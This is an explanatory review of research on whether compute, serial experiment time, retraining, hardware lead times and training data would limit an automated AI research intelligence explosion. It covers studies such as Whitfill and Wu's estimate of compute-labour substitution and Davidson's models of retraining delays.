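Here g keeps rising as a laboratory adds compute, while m levels off, perhaps at ten times its present value. m might level off if researchers eventually designed each experiment as well as possible and gained nothing by splitting their compute among more, smaller ones. In the CES model, doubling the chips doubles the amount of labour a laboratory can use before it reaches a given fraction of the ceiling. In the asymmetric model, new chips speed up research, but extra labour stops helping at the same level as before.

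The reader found this model somewhat plausible but doubted a limit as low as ten, because it would be a coincidence if better researchers stopped being useful just above the level people have reached. The model also implies that if compute and labour grow together for long enough, extra labour eventually becomes worthless. Davidson found this less strange than the reader did, because an experiment a billionth the size of a frontier training run may teach researchers nothing about that run. Both models imply a ceiling for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, and the laboratory could not tell from its own rate of progress which model is right.

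### Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies' own behaviour. Their model of algorithmic progress is

improvement in A per year = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute used for research, and L is the cognitive labour. F is a CES function that combines K and L, θ sets the scale, and λ accounts for the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel. Each proportional improvement makes the next one easier if φ is above 1 and harder if φ is below 1. Once AI can fully replace researchers, L rises with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI.

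The answer depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, however many copies there are. Algorithms can then improve explosively only if φ is above 1, in which case human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this unlikely. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If σ is exactly 1, the same condition applies, but with λ multiplied by labour's share.

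To find σ, Whitfill and Wu ask how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost follows

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and they allow each company its own constant.

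They had to construct most of the data:

- Employees. The business database PitchBook supplies headcounts but does not separate researchers from sales or office staff.
- Wages. Financial statements cover DeepMind for 2014–2023 and OpenAI for 2016–2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay.
- Price of compute. They took rental prices for the chips that each company probably used in each year and converted them into a price per operation.
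- Research compute. The Information, a news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. This adds training compute to the equation, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, more labour adds nothing without more experiments. They also repeat both estimates on parts of the data and with other methods.

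| Data or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An invented example shows why the choice of input reverses the answer. Suppose wages double and the price of compute falls to a tenth, so labour becomes 20 times as expensive relative to compute. A laboratory triples its staff and buys 3,000 times as much compute, or 1,000 times as much per employee. Compute per employee has risen far more than the relative price of labour, and σ is 2.3. The same purchases give a σ of 0.2 if the input is near-frontier experiments and training runs have also grown 3,000-fold. The laboratory can then run only as many of these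 experiments as before, and each one costs 300 times as much. An experiment has become 150 times as expensive relative to an employee, but experiments per employee have fallen only to a third, so the laboratory has hardly economised on them.

We can't tell from the data which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks give similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline σ to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. That value corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, which is inside Davidson's range. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1 too. The main regression has 27 observations, one for each company and year, although the years the paper lists add up to 25.

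The assumption of a fixed ratio of research to training compute is a more serious problem. It keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and Whitfill and Wu concede that their second estimate could be badly wrong if that number actually changed. Because this estimate also controls for training compute, it in effect measures only how headcount moved with relative prices. The ratio itself is also doubtful. Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

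### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Near-frontier experiments matter more if an algorithm's benefit depends on the size of the model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to data on past systems and found little sign that it does. Gains that grow with scale would change the exponents of the scaling laws, and the changes were negligible. The study also produced a widely used estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

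In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this factor by experiment. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The tested changes included the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together, all the changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

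They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimate that switching to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A second change, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale and by much less for small models. Together, on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. For very small training runs, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

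Some of the progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that helped more as computers got bigger. With a fixed number of chips, that part of the progress would stop. Gundlach and colleagues add that a small experiment may not reveal a transformative algorithm at all, which weakens Davidson's hope of extrapolating from ever smaller tests.

However, this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. The study also didn't test data selection or anything developed after 2023. It doesn't directly contradict the statistical analysis by Ho and colleagues, which had to separate the effects of better algorithms and growing compute even though the two rose together.

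Cunningham and colleagues accept that gains have depended on scale. In an extreme model they present, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further has no effect. But they suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

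Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that many innovations needed little compute. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half could have been developed with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

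These figures cover only the experiments in published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at large scale. They also give every innovation equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two innovations. Both studies include the transformer. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, but its greatest advantage appeared only in much larger models. A laboratory with little compute might therefore discover such an idea without learning how valuable it is.

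The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued for five years, a new innovation would take about 100 times as much compute, and a laboratory with the same chips could develop about a hundredth as many. Barnett warns that the trend comes from a period of plentiful compute and that researchers would probably use less if they had to.

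### What 2026 has added

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimate of σ inconclusive and offer no new one. They instead ask how much research effort increases when AI becomes slightly more capable, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining, with no growth in compute or staff, if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out at 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even this an overestimate. They think the gain in research effort per point has been rising, but if σ is below 1, a shortage of compute for experiments would lower it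 again.

They also report a test in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on running them and their experiments. Human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, kept finding improvements for longer as spending rose. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that, on this task, agents run out of good ideas before they run out of affordable experiments, so extra chips alone would not have helped them much.

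To estimate σ itself, Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the experiment could use AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, a doubling may be too small a change to reveal much. If labour and compute each have a share of one half, twice the researchers would raise the pace of research by 41% with ρ near 0, by 40% with ρ = −0.2 and by 33% with ρ = −1, and no manager could reliably distinguish the first two.

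## How long must researchers wait for experiments, training runs and new hardware?

More chips and researchers cannot eliminate every wait in AI research. Experiments take time to run, a large model takes months to train, and building a new data centre takes longer still. These waits matter more the faster researchers think. If an automated researcher thought 50 times as fast as a person, a week-long experiment would feel to it like a wait of about a year.

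Nobody knows how much time-intensive steps slow AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, found no direct evidence on this, although several of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic. There are only arguments, some simple models and researchers' guesses.

### Many experiments at once, or one after another

Suppose an experiment takes four days. A team with 20 unrelated ideas and enough chips can test them all in four days. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the 20 experiments take 80 days, and extra chips do little to shorten that.

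In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this property serial depth. A single experiment has it too, because training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. In practice, dividing each step among more chips can also shorten a run, until exchanging results between the chips takes as much time as the division saves.

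A laboratory could not avoid the wait by running every possible follow-up in advance, because there would be too many. Trammell considers the extreme case of trying every possible model. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the device that stored them.

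A modest version of the idea also quickly requires many more chips. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different follow-up. To finish a chain of three experiments in the time of one, the laboratory must run 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments at once. A chain of ten requires 1,023. The researchers must also know all the possible follow-ups beforehand, which they rarely do. More chips can therefore save some time, but each step added to the chain roughly doubles the number of experiments that must run at once.

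Faster thinking shortens only the gaps between experiments. If a team spends three days studying each result and preparing the next four-day run, it completes 52 runs a year. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts the three days to about an hour and a half. The team then completes 90 runs a year, 1.7 times as many, and would complete only 91 if thinking took no time at all.

AI can do more by wasting fewer runs. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report spending twelve weeks letting AI agents improve two systems behind Amazon's book recommendations. An agent changed the program or its settings, trained the system and kept the change if the results improved, so each run built on earlier ones. A run took 6 to 52 minutes in one system and 9 to 19 hours in the other. Agents did just over 60 runs on the slower system, which add up to at least three to seven weeks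 of running time. Faster thinking by the agent would have saved little of that time.

About 18% of the slower system's runs failed for technical reasons. In one case, a bug made a single chip process 70 million texts for more than ten hours while the others stood idle. Chandran and colleagues later added a second agent that checked the code before each run and caught the same bug when it recurred. If the agents had avoided every such failure, the campaign would have produced useful results at most 1.22 times as fast.

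The agents also gave little weight to how much time and hardware a run needed. They treated a 15-hour run on many chips like a 30-minute test, and used about five of the slow system's runs on ideas they had already recorded as failures. A more careful researcher could have learned as much in fewer runs. The models in these runs were recommendation models, much smaller than frontier language models, but a laboratory whose experiments take weeks would lose more time to each mistake.

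### More researchers or faster ones

Automation would give a laboratory more researchers as well as faster ones. Extra researchers are less valuable than extra speed because they duplicate some of each other's work. As Trammell points out, a factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing.

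Economists often represent this with a parallelisation penalty. They raise the number of researchers to a power below 1:

effective labour = (number of researchers)^λ × (speed of each researcher)

If λ = 0.4, multiplying the number of researchers by 50 multiplies effective labour by 50^0.4, or about five. Making the original researchers five times as fast would have nearly the same effect. If λ = 0.7, the same increase in researchers multiplies effective labour by about 15.

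The 2025 thought experiment *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses three imaginary companies to estimate what this extra labour would achieve. All three have the same total amount of computing power, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
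| Their ability | Median at a frontier company | Similar to frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp has fewer researchers than NormalCorp, an ordinary company, and gives them less time to work. The post's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, automation should speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is 20-fold.

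The comparison allows for the parallelisation penalty. SlowCorp has a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. With λ = 0.7 for SlowCorp and a much harsher λ = 0.3 for AutomatedCorp, both differences amount to a factor of about three.

Like the earlier example of an AI company with 300 slow employees, this one assumes that a gain in labour matters about as much as a loss, which is true in a CES function only when σ is close to 1. The author defends the assumption by imagining aliens who have the same chips as people but think 50 times slower. These aliens could wrongly doubt that researchers working at our speed would achieve much more than the aliens do.

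The thought experiment seems to give AutomatedCorp an advantage that a real company would lack. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a training run with 50,000 chips. A real company has one calendar year, so it could match that run only if 2.5 million chips could share the work and finish it in a tenth of a year. The author tells readers to ignore any such advantage and assume that AutomatedCorp's researchers think faster but its chips get no extra time for long runs. How much waiting slows the company then depends on the research. If the company's work were a single chain of four-day experiments, its researchers could complete only about 1.7 times as many as the team that spends three days thinking between runs. To reach a 20-fold speed-up, they would have to learn more than ten times as much from each experiment.

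Readers of the post raised a different objection. SlowCorp would do badly partly because its methods suit another balance of people and chips. It could not finish an ordinary training run in its one week, and it would have no sensible use for 625,000 chips per person. A SlowCorp that had always faced these limits would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated more of its experiments. This part of its handicap has no counterpart in AutomatedCorp, so the comparison probably overstates the gain from automation.

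Another reader thought that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and expected a speed-up closer to 10x than 20x. A third suggested drawing research as a tree of discoveries that depend on each other. Faster workers hardly help if the tree is deep and narrow, but if it is wide, a laboratory can work around a slow discovery by pursuing others. The author doubted that people would learn more from an invented tree than from the way laboratories divide their work today, and nobody in the discussion had measurements of either.

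### Is there a limit to useful researchers?

Many forecasters include diminishing returns to parallel labour in their models, as Davidson and Houlden do in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Trammell thinks that this penalty alone is not enough. With a fixed penalty such as λ = 0.4, enough researchers can still produce any pace of progress. But today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

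He therefore sets effective research input equal to either the labour and other resources available or the amount that the laboratory can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine with its present tools, whichever is smaller. He calls these tools parallelisation technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. He thinks past research has rarely reached the limit set by these tools because resources grew slowly enough for the tools to keep up. An automated laboratory could multiply its researchers much faster.

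The outcome then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, AI progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology frontier, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing an explosion.

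AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, and they can read each other's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train teams of AIs whose members think more differently from each other than people do.

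*AReaL-RSI* (2026) gives some idea of how much coordination currently helps AI agents. It tested groups of agents on several tasks, including optimising GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Agents with specialised roles and shared experience produced kernels that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. Both ranges cover the same seven comparisons, so in at least one of them, agents that only shared experience must have produced slower kernels than agents working independently.

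The largest of these reductions, 33.9%, makes a kernel about 1.5 times as fast. The test does not show whether coordination would help as much in a far larger workforce. Faster kernels also shorten the experiments themselves, so AI can reduce serial time without waiting for new chips. The gain on a whole experiment is smaller because a kernel is only part of it.

Trammell suggests a more direct test, in which researchers could give ever larger groups of agents the same problem and the same number of days, and record when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work. Training NanoGPT, which METR has already tested agents on, would be a suitable problem. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit on useful group size rises.

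### What researchers expected in 2024

People who run experiments for a living disagree widely about how much the waits matter. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. In this scenario, the copies ran on separate chips, and the company's computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The company would have 900 times as much cognitive labour, or about 117 times as much with a parallelisation exponent of 0.4 applied to the number of copies.

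The next table converts their answers into speed-ups. Some gave different answers for short and long periods, so the last column also lists the amount of ordinary progress they had in mind.

| Researcher | One major project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years' worth), 2–2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 (60 years) |
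| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years), 2.5–3.3 (10 years) |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 (3 years), 5–10 (10 years) |

Amdahl's law shows how different these views are. If the AI copies did everything except waiting 30 times as fast, a project speed-up of 1.5 would mean that waiting took up about two-thirds of the original time, while a speed-up of 10 would mean that it took up only 7%. The calculation is rough, since the researchers also expected the copies to choose better experiments. The first and fifth researchers expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods, while the fourth expected it to fall.

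The researchers said that most of the effort in small experiments went into writing code, both for the experiment and for the feature under test. Faster coding would therefore let a team test many more ideas at small scale. It would help less with large experiments, they said, because teams had already removed most bugs at a smaller scale and had worked hard to keep the chips busy, so computing power was the limit. One researcher said that the laboratory already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

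Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at larger scales. One interviewee doubted that training on people's ratings of a model's answers would improve GPT-2, although the method works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest workable scale ranged from 5% to tenfold.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, so the sample is probably unrepresentative. All five were guessing about a situation that nobody had seen. Their account of what experiments required is more reliable than their forecasts because it describes work they had done, but it dates from before AI wrote most of the code. If coding took most of the effort in small experiments, AI has probably already given laboratories much of the easy speed-up, and the remaining delays increasingly come from the time large experiments take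 to run.

### Training runs that last for months

Chan and colleagues say that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and they call it the most significant of the time-intensive steps. If every new generation of AI researchers needs a new training run, the laboratory cannot fully use its latest discoveries until that run ends. If research moves ten times faster than before, the laboratory could make as many discoveries in those three months as it once made in two and a half years.

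Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the time needed to train new models would probably delay such an explosion without preventing it. A laboratory can use better training algorithms to build a stronger model, to finish training sooner, or to do some of both. In their example, a training run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The laboratory can cut the next run to a third of the length, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain to use on a stronger model.

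If each run is shorter than the last, the total delay can stay below a fixed limit, however many runs there are. Ten generations that each need a three-month run take 30 months. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes 80% as long as the one before, ten generations take 13.4 months, and the total stays under 15 months no matter how many more follow.

Davidson calculated the delay in a separate research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimated very roughly that after full automation, software would have to double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubled. He then treated each generation as two steps, research followed by retraining. To make the cycle twice as fast, the laboratory must halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of efficiency halve the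 research time. A sixth halves the training time, because the laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining has a larger effect if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would mean that two doublings were needed.

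Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. It starts with an AI that has just finished a training run and can do all AI research. Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would reach some limit before then, so the differences between columns matter more than the figures themselves.

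| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long with a 100-day run, and about twice as long with a 30-day run. The two methods give different results because the simple calculation assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes that research is already ten times as fast but the laboratory has not yet shortened its runs. Retraining would therefore matter most if full automation came suddenly.

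Part of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from sharing computing power rather than from waiting, because the version with retraining reserves half of the computing power for it and leaves half for research. That alone should roughly double the time to an explosion, which accounts for almost all of the delay in the 30-day column. Treating research and training as strictly separate steps makes the 20% estimate too high, since laboratories continue their research while a model trains. But Davidson also assumes that half the computation takes half the time. This may not hold if a new algorithm reduces the computation in each training step but not the number of steps, because the steps must run one after another. He accepts that retraining could then slow progress much more.

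Laboratories can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by giving it better tools and instructions or training it further for a short time. Eth and Davidson add that the length of a run is partly a choice. A company that expects slow progress can reasonably spend months on one model, but during a rapid acceleration the model might be out of date before it was finished, so shorter runs would make more sense. Chan and colleagues list similar workarounds and consider it unclear how much these can help. Waits for training would stay long if the largest capability gains still required long runs.

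### New hardware

Buying more chips would relieve many of these constraints, but new hardware takes the longest to get. Chan and colleagues write that a laboratory can use software almost immediately, while improvements in hardware typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

A data centre needs a building, chips, memory and a power connection before it can open. Suppose work on all of these starts at once, and the chips take nine months to arrive, the building takes 12 and the power connection takes 18. Even if AI halved the time needed for the chips and the building, the data centre would still take 18 months to open because of the power connection.

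If research runs ten times as fast as before, an 18-month project takes as long as research that used to take 15 years. The next table repeats this calculation for other waits.

| Wait | Research speed-up of 2 | Research speed-up of 10 | Research speed-up of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day experiment | 8 days | 40 days | 80 days |
| Three-month training run | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 18-month building project | 3 years | 15 years | 30 years |

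The company's supply of chips keeps growing during those 18 months as earlier orders arrive. If it doubles every year, it grows 2.8-fold in that time. At the old pace, the same 15 years' worth of research would have taken long enough for the supply to double 15 times, to about 33,000 times as many chips. Hardware therefore grows very little relative to the amount of research being done. If much of the past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the company might be unable to keep up a tenfold pace.

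New hardware matters more in a slower acceleration. At twice the old pace, ten years' worth of research takes five years. If the number of chips doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in that time. New data centres, including some that the company ordered after the acceleration began, would then have a large effect on the outcome.

The number of chips may also grow more slowly in future. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* predicts that growth in computing power will slow by around 2030 if AI has not become extremely capable by then. Continued growth would require enormous investment. AI chips are also taking up a growing share of chip factories' capacity, which leaves less to divert from other products. Once no more capacity can be diverted, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories or get more out of existing ones.

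A single laboratory can get more chips for research without waiting for new ones to be built. It can quickly rent them from other companies or move its own from serving customers, though either option costs money. One of Forethought's interviewees expected an automated company to have some of its AI workers earn money to pay for more computing power. Others thought AI would help design better chips. But renting only moves existing chips between users, and a better design still has to be manufactured.

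AI could shorten the planning of a data centre first, since drawing up designs, comparing suppliers and preparing applications are office work. Manufacturing and construction would probably take longer to speed up because they need machines as well as ideas. Trammell thinks people might redesign and rebuild a factory much more quickly once they have better tools and robots, but factories running at today's speed have to make those robots first.

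## Do data work and evaluation hold research back?

Researchers need training data and a reliable way to tell whether training improved the model. AI helps with both, but people still supply many of the examples and check many of the tests. If either falls behind coding, a laboratory can produce new versions of a model faster than it can supply data for them or evaluate them.

### Text, demonstrations and tasks

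A language model first learns to predict a very large amount of text, which engineers collect, filter and mix. Some AI leaders warn that developers have used up the good text. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, disputes this. Training sets of publicly known size come to only a few hundred terabytes, and the essay treats access to the rest of the world's data as the real problem.

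AI models also learn by imitating demonstrations, in which a specialist does a task step by step. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Someone has to build the software in which the model acts (the environment), write the task and program the grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, give an example in which the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

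Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, but using one costs more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each use involves 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. It also assumes five uses over the task's lifetime, for a total of $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks and gains if laboratories pay more for them, but the calculation shows how a faulty $200 task can waste far more than $200 in compute.

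Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, the common training methods have nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A laboratory whose models improved ten times as fast would therefore need harder tasks about ten times as often.

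The interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. One founder said that experts were easy enough to find but hard to manage. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier laboratories, disagrees that experts are easy to find. He says in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, that his work on attacks against AI models needs top specialists, and that there are very few of them. Both may be right, since the supply of experts may differ between their fields.

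### Why data might slow self-improvement

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI that automates AI research will not soon become superhuman at everything else. He says AI systems get good at what they can practise, and most kinds of work give them nothing to practise on. The web has plenty of writing about running a company or negotiating, but hardly any record of the steps themselves. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself.

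Reed argues that even an enormous gain in data efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data does not exist. This is his answer to the common reply that better algorithms will learn from less data, as people do. He also doubts that AI could simulate the missing data, because what customers or voters want becomes known only when they choose, and an AI cannot check a simulation of something it doesn't yet understand. A laboratory cut off from the world would keep raising its test scores without knowing whether they meant anything. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

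Reed told Transformer that the shortage applies to AI research too, although this argument alone would not limit research that is mostly programming on the laboratory's own computers. Designing experiments, judging ideas and running huge computer clusters depend on knowledge that people carry in their heads. He expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, gathering enough recordings for a first attempt would take months, and the attempt would fail.

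Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, agrees with part of this. Coding data is abundant, but much less data shows good research judgement. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, a laboratory may have to build training tasks for most parts of the research process, which Davidson accepts could significantly delay full automation.

He and Reed part ways over what happens afterwards. Davidson argues that more experiments don't require more data, because a laboratory can use the same data in each one. AI research also takes place inside the company, which can watch where its AI fails and build training tasks for exactly those failures. He still expects two slowdowns:

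- The human-quality ceiling. Until now, laboratories have improved their data mostly by extracting what experts already know. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, which takes more thought and more computing power.
- The paradigm tax. Models understand today's methods thanks to millions of tutorials, posts and programs. A method that AI has just invented has no such literature, so the AI will be worse at using it until it has written a large and varied set of examples or learned to manage with fewer.

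Davidson would be surprised if data work and evaluation made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He also argues that they would not stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose four successive improvements would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each is still half as long as the one before. But if the first were not delayed, the second took twice as long, the third four times as long and the fourth eight times as long, each would take 12 months. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to the truth.

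Davidson also points out that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, extrapolate past gains in algorithms, and that a large part of those gains may have come from better data. If so, the forecasts assume that data will keep improving, which could become harder above the human level. But data in many fields is already close to that level, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

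### Where the substitutes for human data have worked

Synthetic data (training material that AI produces) has worked best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can generate many problems, and the laboratory keeps those whose solutions pass the check. *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 53.8% relative improvement on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from a self-training method that used less than 1.2% extra data. Such a gain could mean a rise from 20% to 31%. Laboratories also routinely train small models on the output of large ones, but this only passes on abilities the large model already has.

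AI has also succeeded at games. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, since a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Developers of self-driving cars tried a similar approach, but it has taken them decades because they have to test each version safely on real roads.

AI-built environments have a more mixed record. The method in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* uses a model's unfinished attempts as new starting points for practice, which creates more tasks of kinds that people already know how to score. Building new environments is harder. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that people use AI to copy websites and get copies with too many bugs to be useful for training. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to scale up too quickly will "just produce slop".

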